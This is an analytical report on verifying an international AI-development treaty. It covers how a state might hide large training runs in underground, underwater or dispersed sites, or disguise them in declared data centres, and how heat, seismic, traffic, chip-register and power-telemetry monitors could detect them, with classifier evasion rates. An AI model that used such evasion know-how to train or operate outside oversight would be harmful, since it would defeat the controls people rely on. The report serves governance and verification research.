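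Nearly all the electricity that a data centre draws turns into heat, which has to leave the site as fast as the chips produce it. A site that draws 100 megawatts could run between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on how much power the other equipment needs, and would produce about 100 million joules of heat every second. Warming a cubic metre of water by 1 °C takes about 4.2 million joules, so the site could remove its heat by warming about 2.4 cubic metres of water per second by 10 °C. Cooling towers need much less water. Evaporating a kilogram absorbs about 2.4 million joules, so the towers would evaporate roughly 3,600 tonnes a day.

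Air carries far less heat than water, so fans would have to move about 8,300 cubic metres of air per second to remove the same amount of heat with a 10 °C rise in air temperature. The surrounding rock can't absorb enough of the heat either, because heat spreads only about ten metres from a tunnel wall in a year. A large underground site therefore needs pipes or shafts to carry its heat outside.

How easily outsiders could notice the heat depends on where it comes out. The warm water would heat a river carrying 240 cubic metres per second by only 0.1 °C, but it would heat a stream with a twentieth of that flow by 2 °C. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a study that used satellites to track warm water up to 100 kilometres from a South Korean nuclear plant. But that plant had a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts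 and would have released roughly twice that as heat, over a hundred times as much as the site in this example.

A state can also reduce its heat output by working slowly. It could break the draft treaty's ban in a year with 80 H100s, which would produce only about 80 kilowatts of heat. Two litres of water per second could carry that away.

### Digging

The digging may be easier to see than the finished site. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 2,000 square metres for 10,000 H100-equivalents, so 100,000 would need about 20,000 square metres. If the halls were eight metres high, builders would have to remove 160,000 cubic metres of rock, plus more for access tunnels, pumps and transformers. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so the halls alone would produce about 20,000 lorry loads of 12 cubic metres each, or 55 a day for a year. The lorries would also need a road and somewhere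 to tip the rock. A site for 1,000 H100-equivalents would produce only about 200 loads, which could pass as spoil from an ordinary basement or car park.

A state could avoid most of this by using an existing mine or cave. Teague and colleagues think that builders could present the remaining work as mining or civil engineering. Suitable natural caves exist. According to Asia Times, a Chinese geologist said in 2018 that a spacious limestone cave near Beijing would be a good place for a nuclear-resistant bunker, partly because it had its own water. A data centre would need that water even more than a bunker.

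Builders can also cover the excavation, although the cover may attract attention. China put inflatable domes over work at two suspected missile silo fields, Yumen and Hami. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* points out that identical domes stood at a known missile training area, which implied the three sites were connected. A radar satellite imaged one dome in July 2021, but the image showed little besides the dome's frame and the outlines of some structures.

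A site that nobody notices during construction can stay out of public view for a long time. A Chinese submarine base inside a cave had existed for nearly three decades, known to the public only through rumours, when the Federation of American Scientists and another research group published satellite photographs of it. Intelligence agencies may have known much more, so the case is better evidence of what outside researchers can find than of what a government can.

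### What instruments can detect through rock

Measurements from the surface give only indirect evidence of what lies below, as the National Academies explain in a study of underground surveying. Instruments record small changes in gravity, temperature or vibration, and an analyst has to infer the cause.

Gravity is slightly weaker above an empty space. The 160,000-cubic-metre hall, at a depth of 100 metres, would reduce gravity on the ground directly above it by about two parts in ten million, which a surveyor with a good instrument could measure. From an aircraft a kilometre higher, the effect would be about eighty times smaller, well below what airborne instruments can detect. Even on the ground, a natural cave or a patch of lighter rock can have the same effect.

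Depth also limits what thermal cameras can detect. A hall under a few metres of soil might warm the ground above it within a few years, but heat from a hall 100 metres down would take centuries to reach the surface. The camera has to detect the heat where the pipes or air shafts come out.

Vibration is more informative because it comes from running machinery. Koopmanschap and Barten note that seismic sensors can pick up cooling compressors and fans that no satellite could see. Duckworth's *Counter Underground Facilities* describes a prototype from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that used a network of ground sensors to detect sound, vibration and electromagnetic signals from activity underground. Such sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a particular hill, but a verifier cannot search a country with them. The operator could also mount the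 machines on dampers to reduce the vibration.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that geophysical methods may be unable to tell a data centre from other underground works, and recommends that verifiers concentrate on tracking chips instead of counting on finding secret sites. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Geophysical Signatures for Underground Structures*, which describes a project to combine existing seismic and gravity data, says that detection currently relies on "random tips and human intelligence". If that is right, verifiers will usually need someone to tell them where to look before they can use geophysical methods.

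### Military cover and the site near Beijing

Armed forces build many underground facilities, and they have reasons for secrecy unrelated to AI. The Pentagon says that China has thousands of underground military facilities and builds more every year, according to The Week's *Inside China's expanding underground bunkers, nuclear arsenal* (2024). The Washington Times (2023) described an earlier Pentagon report that listed tunnels, rail lines, factories, and air and naval bases. An earthquake in Sichuan province in 2008 revealed some of the evidence for this network.

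An underground data centre on a military base would have guards, closed airspace and an explanation for the excavated earth. The government would also have a credible excuse for turning inspectors away, since armies don't want foreigners in their command bunkers. Iran built a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain on a military base.

A construction site southwest of Beijing shows how hard this kind of evidence is to interpret. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military command centre there at least ten times the size of the Pentagon. The site covers about 600 hectares, and major work began in mid-2024, according to AsiaNews' summary of the report, *A military command centre 10 times larger than the Pentagon* (2025). Signs banned drones and photography, and guards turned people away. The site had no property developers' showrooms, and there was no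 official mention of it on the Chinese internet. No military presence was visible, though a shopkeeper told the newspaper it was a military area.

Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, counted at least 100 cranes over five square kilometres. According to UNN's *China builds huge new military command center in Beijing*, the images suggested to him that several underground facilities might be under construction, perhaps linked by passages, but he wanted more data. Two people close to Taiwan's defence ministry agreed that the site was probably a command centre. Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taiwanese think tank, thought the area was too large for an ordinary camp or academy and suggested an administrative complex or a large training centre. The Chinese army already has a command headquarters nearby, which state television has described as 100 metres underground.

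Joe Webster, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, proposes in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could hide a data centre for advanced AI. He argues that the site's military purpose would explain the security, that it has room for a very large cluster, and that a neighbouring lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. He says he found no public evidence of AI computing there.

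The pits, cranes and guards do little to support his idea, because a bunker or a training base would need them too. The lake may be a worse hiding place than he suggests. Teague and colleagues calculate that releasing 150 megawatts of heat into calm water would warm it by about 0.7 °C if the heat mixed to a depth of 35 metres, and by 2.4 °C if summer layering kept it in the top ten metres. Both figures exceed the normal variation in surface temperature in the steadier ocean basins, which is 0.3 to 0.5 °C. A power supply far larger than a headquarters needs, or a steady flow of warm water in winter, would be useful evidence of a data centre.

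### Making electricity on site

A site that generates its own power never appears in a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a fairly easy way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. They say policies that encourage data centres to bring their own generators may make the practice look normal.

But generators need fuel. At 40 percent efficiency, a 100-megawatt diesel plant would burn about 600,000 litres a day, or 20 large road tankers. A gas pipeline would replace the tankers, but somebody would have to dig a trench for it and account for the gas. The generators would also give off another 150 megawatts of heat, much of it in hot exhaust. Solar panels need no fuel, but to supply 100 megawatts day and night they would cover several square kilometres and need an enormous bank of batteries.

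A small project would face almost none of these difficulties. A generator supplying 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100s, would burn 600 litres of diesel a day, so one tanker load could run it for seven weeks. Farms, quarries and telephone masts regularly receive similar deliveries.

For a large project, a nuclear reactor would avoid the fuel deliveries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that a state could use reactors like those on aircraft carriers. They are compact and can run for years without new fuel. Few navies have nuclear propulsion, but the American and Chinese navies, which matter most here, both do. A reactor would make the heat problem worse, because it turns only about a third of its heat into electricity. A site with 100 megawatts of computers would have to get rid of about 300 megawatts of heat, enough to warm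 seven cubic metres of water per second by 10 °C. The state would also need to take reactors and trained crews from its naval programme, which other countries already watch closely.

### What an air gap hides

An air gap, the complete separation of a computer system from outside networks, would do little to hinder a training project. Chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the site's internal network. The only outside traffic is occasional downloads of data or software and uploads of saved models, and an operator can avoid even those by carrying the files in and out. The text used to train a large model takes up tens of terabytes, which fits on a few drives in a briefcase.

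An air gap removes most of what a verifier could learn by monitoring internet traffic, and makes it much harder to break into the computers remotely. It doesn't hide the site's heat, fuel use or construction. Suppliers and workers still use telephones and email elsewhere, and somebody has to carry data in and out on drives. The finished model is also less useful while it stays inside, because other government offices can't query it over a network. Connecting them would create the outside traffic the air gap was meant to prevent.

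### Building and repairing an underwater site

The sea provides ample cooling and hides everything below the surface from cameras. An underwater data centre consists of sealed pods on the seabed, with a cable to shore for power and data. Microsoft's Project Natick ran one with 864 servers off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than one percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, which Microsoft attributed to the dry nitrogen inside and the absence of people to jostle the equipment. Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander is the only one now operating underwater data centres commercially. Its newest, near Shanghai, ran at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and is only partly submerged.

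Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under water. They estimate that the chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts, and that other server parts and network switches would bring the total to about 150. With denser hardware, such as Nvidia's newer H200 or B200 chips, the total could reach 200. Submarine power cables already carry much larger loads. At two megawatts per pod, more than anyone has verifiably run under water, the cluster would need 75 to 100 pods. Spaced 15 to 30 metres apart, they would cover between 1.7 and 9 hectares.

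Connecting the pods would be difficult, because the cheaper optical cables used between racks reach only about 50 metres and even the smallest of these layouts is wider than that. Repairs would be harder still. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians on land often fix these faults by unplugging a network part and plugging it back in, or by cleaning dust off a fibre. Under water, they couldn't reach a failed part until a ship raised the pod. Nitrogen helps to preserve the chips but doesn't prevent the optical faults. Teague and colleagues think that a state could compensate with spare chips and duplicate connections, but that this would take a lot of money and time.

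The repair problem is much worse for larger runs. At Meta's rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would have about 14 interruptions, however many chips share the work. Even if each one permanently disabled a server with eight chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose only about 112. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have about 14,000 interruptions, more than the cluster's 12,500 servers, though most faults don't permanently disable a server. A state would have little reason to do the smaller run under water, since 80 chips in a basement could finish it in a year.

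### Detecting an underwater site

Thermal images would probably miss a working site in open water. Teague and colleagues calculate that even a tightly packed cluster releasing 200 megawatts of heat would warm the surface by less than 0.3 °C if the current were faster than 0.17 metres per second, as coastal currents usually are. The satellites that measure sea temperature accurately have coarse resolution, and clouds often block their view. A verifier who averaged many images of the same spot might detect a smaller but constant difference, so hiding a site this way may be somewhat harder than the calculation implies.

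Sound is a slightly better clue. The transformers would hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate that a listening device could detect the hum from roughly 5 to 20 kilometres away, with a large margin of error. The device would therefore generally have to be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from its coast. The US Navy's long-range listening network would help little, because it depends on sound travelling through deep water. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies, so the verifier would have to identify the source. A small robotic submarine could do that by scanning the seabed with sonar, but the state might detect it. Teague and colleagues think an agreement would need to explicitly permit such surveys, in which case a state's refusal to accept them would itself be suspicious.

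They think detection is much more likely during construction. Between 14 and 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and making the pods takes similar skills. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay large enough power cables. Commercial ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot ships that have switched theirs off. Later, ships raising pods for repair would keep returning to the same patch of sea.

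Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to choose an underground site or a disguised industrial building than an underwater one. Either might be easier to detect once it was running, but its builders could use ordinary lorries and its technicians could reach a broken server on foot. This seems right for a state that starts after an agreement is in force, but one that starts earlier has less to fear from satellites watching cable ships, because it could lay the cable and sink the pods as part of a commercial project like Highlander's.

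## Finding one training run spread over many small sites

A state that cannot hide one large data centre could divide its chips among many small ones, each no more conspicuous than a supermarket or an office. Until recently, the chips in such a network would have spent nearly all their time waiting for data from each other. Newer methods let distant sites train one model while exchanging updates only rarely, so a verifier can no longer assume that a large training run needs a large building.

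### Why developers normally keep chips together

The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide each model among many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another at every step of training. Developers also train several copies of the model at once on different text. After each step they combine the copies' gradients (the adjustments that would reduce each copy's errors) and apply the same change to every copy. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over the internet, gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links between chips in one machine and tens of gigabytes per second for links between machines in a data centre.

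The traffic between copies is easy to estimate:

bandwidth = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ time between exchanges

A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the sites exchange a full update of that size after every 10-second step, each site has to send 160 gigabits per second. Home connections typically upload at about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over such connections would take 5,000 years.

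If the sites exchange updates only every 500 steps, or once every 83 minutes, the required bandwidth falls to about 0.3 gigabits per second, which a good business connection can carry. Compressing the updates a hundredfold would reduce it to about 3 megabits per second. Each site also has to receive the combined update, so traffic flows in both directions.

### How low-communication training works

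The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text. It trains its copy for a few dozen or a few hundred steps without contacting the others, then calculates how much each weight has changed. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared model, and start the next round from the result. They also carry over part of the change from previous rounds, which works much better than plain averaging. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the ideal arrangement, in which the chips training each copy are together on fast links and only the averaging uses slow ones.

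*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method with eight groups of chips. The model performed as well as one trained with constant synchronisation, while the groups communicated 500 times less than that approach requires.

However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging two good sets of weights can produce a set worse than either. Epoch AI estimates from later experiments that going from one site to eight lowers the model's quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. That is a long extrapolation from eight sites, and the loss seems to shrink as models get larger.

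Developers have since reduced the traffic further. They can synchronise one part of the model at a time while the chips keep training, which avoids bursts of data. They can also send only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits each, and save what they left out for a later round.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version in which sites do not have to wait for each other. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives less weight to sites that have processed less text. If one site fails, the others carry on. The sites can also use different chips. In one test, the slowest group ran at least 18 percent behind the fastest, with little effect on the result. This would suit a state hiding a mixture of smuggled and older chips.

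### What developers have done over real links

*Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement (Douillard, 2026), puts the bandwidth needed to train across eight data centres at 0.84 gigabits per second in simulation, compared with 198 for the conventional method. In the accompanying paper's simulation of hardware failures on 1.2 million chips, a conventional run did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for a run divided into eight groups.

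The team measured quality on models it actually trained. Models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, trained in eight groups, scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed.

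Other developers have used the public internet. The table shows three of their runs.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Total compute | Share of time spent training, not synchronising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 single chips in 5 data centres | About 7 × 10^20 FLOP | 82% |

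*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) is the most important of these for a verifier because it produced a finished model with about half the compute that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed 146-fold. At least 70 different participants contributed over the run, with an average of 17 at any one time.

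The finished Covenant-72B model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6 to LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3. The comparison probably makes dispersed training look better than it is, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and Covenant-72B learned from newer text. Patel and Han found that newer data helps so much that this advantage could hide a substantial loss from dispersal. Google made a fairer comparison by training the same models both ways, but those models were much smaller.

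The quality of a model trained this way also depends on the training method and the data. Lidin and colleagues tested Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that another group had trained over the internet on slightly more text. It scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, where random guessing gives about 25 percent.

In DiLoCo-style training, each site has to hold a whole copy of the model. Orion-100B avoided this by dividing each copy among 16 separate A100 chips. The chips had to exchange data constantly, so the developers compressed it 64-fold. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the chips trained at about 65 percent of the speed they would have reached in one data centre. Including the time spent synchronising, they trained at a little over half the data-centre speed. The developers stopped after two days because of the cost, so the run gives little evidence of how good a finished model would be.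 At its average speed, the network would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did.

Pluralis, an AI company, has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. This is good evidence that many very small sites can train a model together, though this model is a tenth the size of Covenant-72B. Another company, 0G, has tested its training software on a model with 107 billion parameters, but presented this as a demonstration of the software rather than a finished model.

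Some kinds of post-training are easier to disperse than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation goes into having the model attempt problems, and the sites that do this only need to send back text and occasionally receive new weights. Prime Intellect, a company, used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. A hidden project that had stolen a good model could therefore skip pre-training and improve the model over a dispersed network.

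In December 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest conventional ones. Epoch AI thought much bigger runs of this kind were technically feasible but doubted that the developers doing them could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A state, however, could supply the chips itself.

### The 16-chip rule and its revision

The draft treaty sets a registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to perform a task together. The last condition covers a dispersed training run, but an inspector who found one site with 16 chips would have found a site that is legal on its own, and the owner could deny any connection to the others.

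MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), published in April by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty, calls this "a sort of loophole". The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the links AI developers use but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. They expected ordinary connections to be too slow for training. (Low-communication training also threatens limits on the links between groups of chips inside monitored data centres, as MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* points out.)

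The full analysis, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), followed in May. Rahman built a simulator from published experiments and used it to look for the cheapest network of sites below the 16-chip limit that could complete a given run in about two years. Each site had a connection of only 100 megabits per second.

| Training compute, after losses from dispersal | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute needed for an equally good model in one data centre |
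|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first row shows that two small offices could break the draft treaty's ban. The last column is more encouraging for the treaty, because going from 34 sites to 4,706 costs over 120 times as much but yields a model worth only about three times the compute. Small sites have too little memory for a large model, so the project has to keep training a small one past the point where a larger one would learn more from the same computation. Splitting the model between sites avoids this, but over slow links it makes training slower and less accurate. Rahman notes that the last column is somewhat too pessimistic about these models, since developers often choose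 to train smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to run.

The figures for the biggest networks are the least reliable. Rahman fitted the simulator's main factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to networks with up to 250 times more copies. The simulations also assume that the project never runs out of fresh text. But the conclusion that a dispersed run could exceed 10^24 FLOP hardly depends on extrapolation, because the run that trained Covenant-72B used about half that much.

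MIRI responded by adding a memory limit. A cluster would also need registration if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The old rule counted only speed, so a site could have 50 of the older A100 chips, with 4,000 gigabytes between them, and remain just below the limit. Under the new rule, the largest model that fits in an unregistered site falls from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Rahman estimates that a hidden project would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50 percent more. (The April summary said that the cost nearly doubled.)

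The new limit would not affect the cheapest violation, the two-site network in the table, because the 16 H100s at each site have exactly the permitted amount of memory. Faster internet connections would also weaken the limit. With one gigabit per second at each site, Rahman's cheapest network for 10^25 FLOP has 16 sites with 16 H100s each, so each site would also comply. This network costs $13 million and produces a model nearly as good as the 34-site network's. Such connections are not hard to get, since the chips in Orion-100B already had median connection speeds of about 0.9 gigabits per second for uploads and 1.3 for downloads.

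By the specifications Rahman uses, eight B200s equal about 18 H100s and have about 1,540 gigabytes of memory. Covenant-72B's sites would therefore have slightly exceeded both limits.

### Detecting the network

Monitoring internet traffic is probably a poor way to find a dispersed run. Most traffic is encrypted, so a verifier could see only how much data moves, when, and between which addresses. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), these clues might reveal a run divided among several cloud companies, but only if the companies shared information. Sites can also exchange data infrequently and irregularly. In the INTELLECT-1 run, they trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges.

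Rahman calculates that each site in a run above 10^25 FLOP could use less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average upload speed of an American home. Few homes use their full connection all day, however. A steady 40 megabits per second adds up to about 430 gigabytes a day, which would stand out on a residential street but not in an office that backs up video. Traffic records would be more useful after inspectors had found one site, because they could then check which addresses it had communicated with.

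Purchases are a better clue, because dispersed training is inefficient and needs more chips than training in one building. Rahman estimates that with slow connections, the hardware for 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much. A register of chips therefore works at least as well against a dispersed network as against a single site, as long as the state did not hide the chips before the register began. Banks already look for customers who split a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules, and investigators could look for chip purchases divided in the same way. This works best against private companies, because a government could pay from a secret budget and deliver the chips in army lorries.

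Random inspections would be nearly useless against small sites. The United States and Russia each carried out up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces under their last arms control treaty. At that rate, even with a list of addresses, inspectors would take almost two years to visit the 34 sites in Rahman's second network. They would need good leads and would have to visit several sites at once, because the network could keep training after losing one site and its operators could clear out the others.

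The people who run the sites may be the network's weakest point. If interruptions were as frequent per chip as in Meta's Llama 3 training, a network of 80,000 H100s would have about 38 a day. In one data centre, an on-site crew could deal with them. With 16 chips per site, they would occur at about 38 different addresses each day, and any given site would have one about every four months. Technicians could fix some faults remotely and ignore others, but a large network would still need many more drivers, landlords and installers than a single data centre would, and any of them might talk.

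MIRI concludes that these methods together make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret. But it assumes tens of thousands of sites, and none of Rahman's networks has more than 4,706. An operation with two sites, or even 34, could rely on a small group of trusted people. Rahman is also more cautious about how well the methods work against states. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups but poor against a state, because one country cannot easily protect informants in another. Chip registers, memory limits and inspections each get a medium rating against states, and no method gets a high one.

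### A few large sites or thousands of small ones

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if dispersed training keeps scaling, verifiers could lose the ability to physically detect the largest training runs within a decade. It cites the sceptical view that AI compute is "just distributed computing", which nobody could govern without controlling all computing infrastructure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more optimistic but accepts that a verifier must rule out large scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres.

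Whether dispersal helps a state depends on the number of sites. Suppose a state has 80,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a year at a single site. The table shows how long an equally good run would take if every eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplied the compute needed by 1.5, as in Epoch AI's extrapolation. The last column shows how high the yearly chance of discovery would have to be for each site to give the verifier a 50% chance of finding at least one before the run ended, assuming that discoveries are independent.

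| Chips per site | Sites | Power per site | Time needed | Yearly chance of discovery per site for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1 | 80 megawatts | 1 year | 50% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 10 megawatts | 1.5 years | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 1 megawatt | 2.3 years | 0.37% |
| 16 | 5,000 | 16 kilowatts | At least 5 years | 0.003% |

The bottom row looks like a bad choice for the state. Each site draws only about as much power as a dozen American homes, but the state would have to keep the yearly risk at each one below about 1 in 38,000. The five-year estimate is also optimistic, because it doesn't account for the shortage of memory. Rahman's largest network has about 75,000 H100s and takes two years to produce a model equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training. In one data centre, the same chips could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, nearly a hundred times as much. Faster links would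 narrow the gap, but the state would be wasting most of the capacity of the chips it had hidden.

Eight sites of 10 megawatts would waste far less. Google's experiments used a similar number of groups, and each site would have enough memory for a very large model. The state could connect the sites with its own fibre, so their traffic would never cross the public internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined a much larger version, which Rahman describes as a 10-gigawatt run across 23 data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and judged it technically feasible. But sites of 10 megawatts are about the smallest that satellite searches have found reliably, so the verifier would have eight chances to find one.

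The middle case, with 80 sites, may be the most worrying. A one-megawatt building looks ordinary from above, yet it could hold 1,000 chips with a total of 80 terabytes of memory, enough for a very large model. Nobody has published a training run with this many sites of this size, so the estimate of 2.3 years could easily be wrong. The state would also need to staff and connect all 80 sites. Each site would violate the draft treaty by itself, so inspectors who found one would not have to prove that it belonged to a network.

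Spreading chips over many sites does not hide them from a count, because the verifier's chip balance is the same whether they are in one building or 5,000. A state that wanted 80,000 H100s would still have to keep them off the register, and it would have to hide even more to finish on time. At the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the count is too imprecise to help, but dispersal also gains the state little, because a single container of chips could do the work without being detected by satellite.

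## Telling forbidden training from permitted work in declared data centres

A state could also declare its chips and lie about their use. It might report a forbidden training run as answering customers' questions, as a weather simulation, or as research below the compute threshold. Or it might use a front company to rent chips in another country, whose government would declare the data centre in good faith. Inspectors can attach instruments to declared chips, but a state with 100,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours.

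### How training differs from other work

In each training cycle, a forward pass runs data through the model, a backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and an update adjusts the weights. Running a finished model takes only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, as Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

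The training cycle is visible in power use. On a single chip, the weight update stands out most, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). The update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the chip's power draw briefly dips. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models these pauses as drops in power of about 30 percent, roughly once a second. A data centre serving customers lacks this steady rhythm because their requests arrive irregularly.

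| | Training a large model | Running a model for customers | Scientific simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | High, with regular dips | Irregular | Depends on the program, often regular |
| Memory | Often about 16 bytes per weight, for the weights, gradients and update records | One or two bytes per weight, plus working memory for each conversation | The state of the simulated system, such as wind and temperature at each point |
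| Traffic between racks | Very heavy | Light | Often heavy |
| Usual number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit | 64-bit or 32-bit |

Training produces far more network traffic than permitted work. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a Google rack with about 100 H100-equivalents takes in about 20 kilobytes of text per second. The fast cables that link racks for training carry about 400 gigabytes per second, 20 million times as much.

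Number formats are a good clue for an inspector who can read the program. Weather models have traditionally used 64-bit or 32-bit numbers, and an H100 is about 15 times slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit. A program declared as a weather simulation that used 8-bit numbers throughout would need explaining. A power meter can't show the number format, though, and when a simulation repeats the same steps, its power use can rise and fall much as it does in training.

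Some of these differences may fade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that as models gain more from extra computation while they run, regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and running a model.

### Recognising training from measurements

Workload classification means inferring what chips are doing from measurements like these. In the largest published test, Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Of these runs, 867 were for training, 352 were for running finished models, and the rest were for other work such as simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

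The classifier was right about whether a run was training in 98.2 percent of cases, but it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the runs that were not training. At that rate, a data centre that ran 10,000 jobs, none of them training, would have about 300 false alarms to explain.

The training runs included 421 disguised ones, in 20 families. Some slowed the chips down, some mixed training with permitted work, and others imitated cryptocurrency mining. To see how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar disguise, Rahman and Tajdari left out one family at a time, trained the classifier on everything else, and tested it on the missing family. It caught 92 percent of the runs on average, but less than 90 percent in five families and only 43 percent in the worst case. It did best on training spread over several chips, catching at least 99.6 percent of it. This is encouraging because a large run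 has to use many chips, although none of these runs used more than eight.

The chips' owner controls the software that reports these readings and could forge them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip, where that software could not alter the measurement. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training a model, running one and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

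Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. For each of three disguises, the classifier caught at least 99 percent of the recordings without having been trained on that disguise. The fourth disguise was to train only a small set of added weights and hide the updates among long stretches of ordinary use. The classifier caught between 48 and 88 percent of these recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule to detect the dip in power during an update, which raised the rate to at least 98 percent.

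A verifier can also check whether the chips are doing anything other than their declared work, which doesn't require recognising training. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods suggests that inspectors record samples of a data centre's permitted work and compare later measurements with them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 chip. The detector learned only from recordings of an idle chip and of a chip running a small model. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In another test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

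That result is better than Rahman and Tajdari's, but the conditions were easier. Kimpson's test did not include the disguise that had worked best against the other classifiers, or an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat the detector. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared activity, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be far too many in practice, since 10,000 chips would produce over 1,100 an hour. An alarm means only that the work is undeclared, so a new customer with an unusual program could set one off. Inspectors would need to record every permitted kind of work and ensure that nobody was training a model during the recording.

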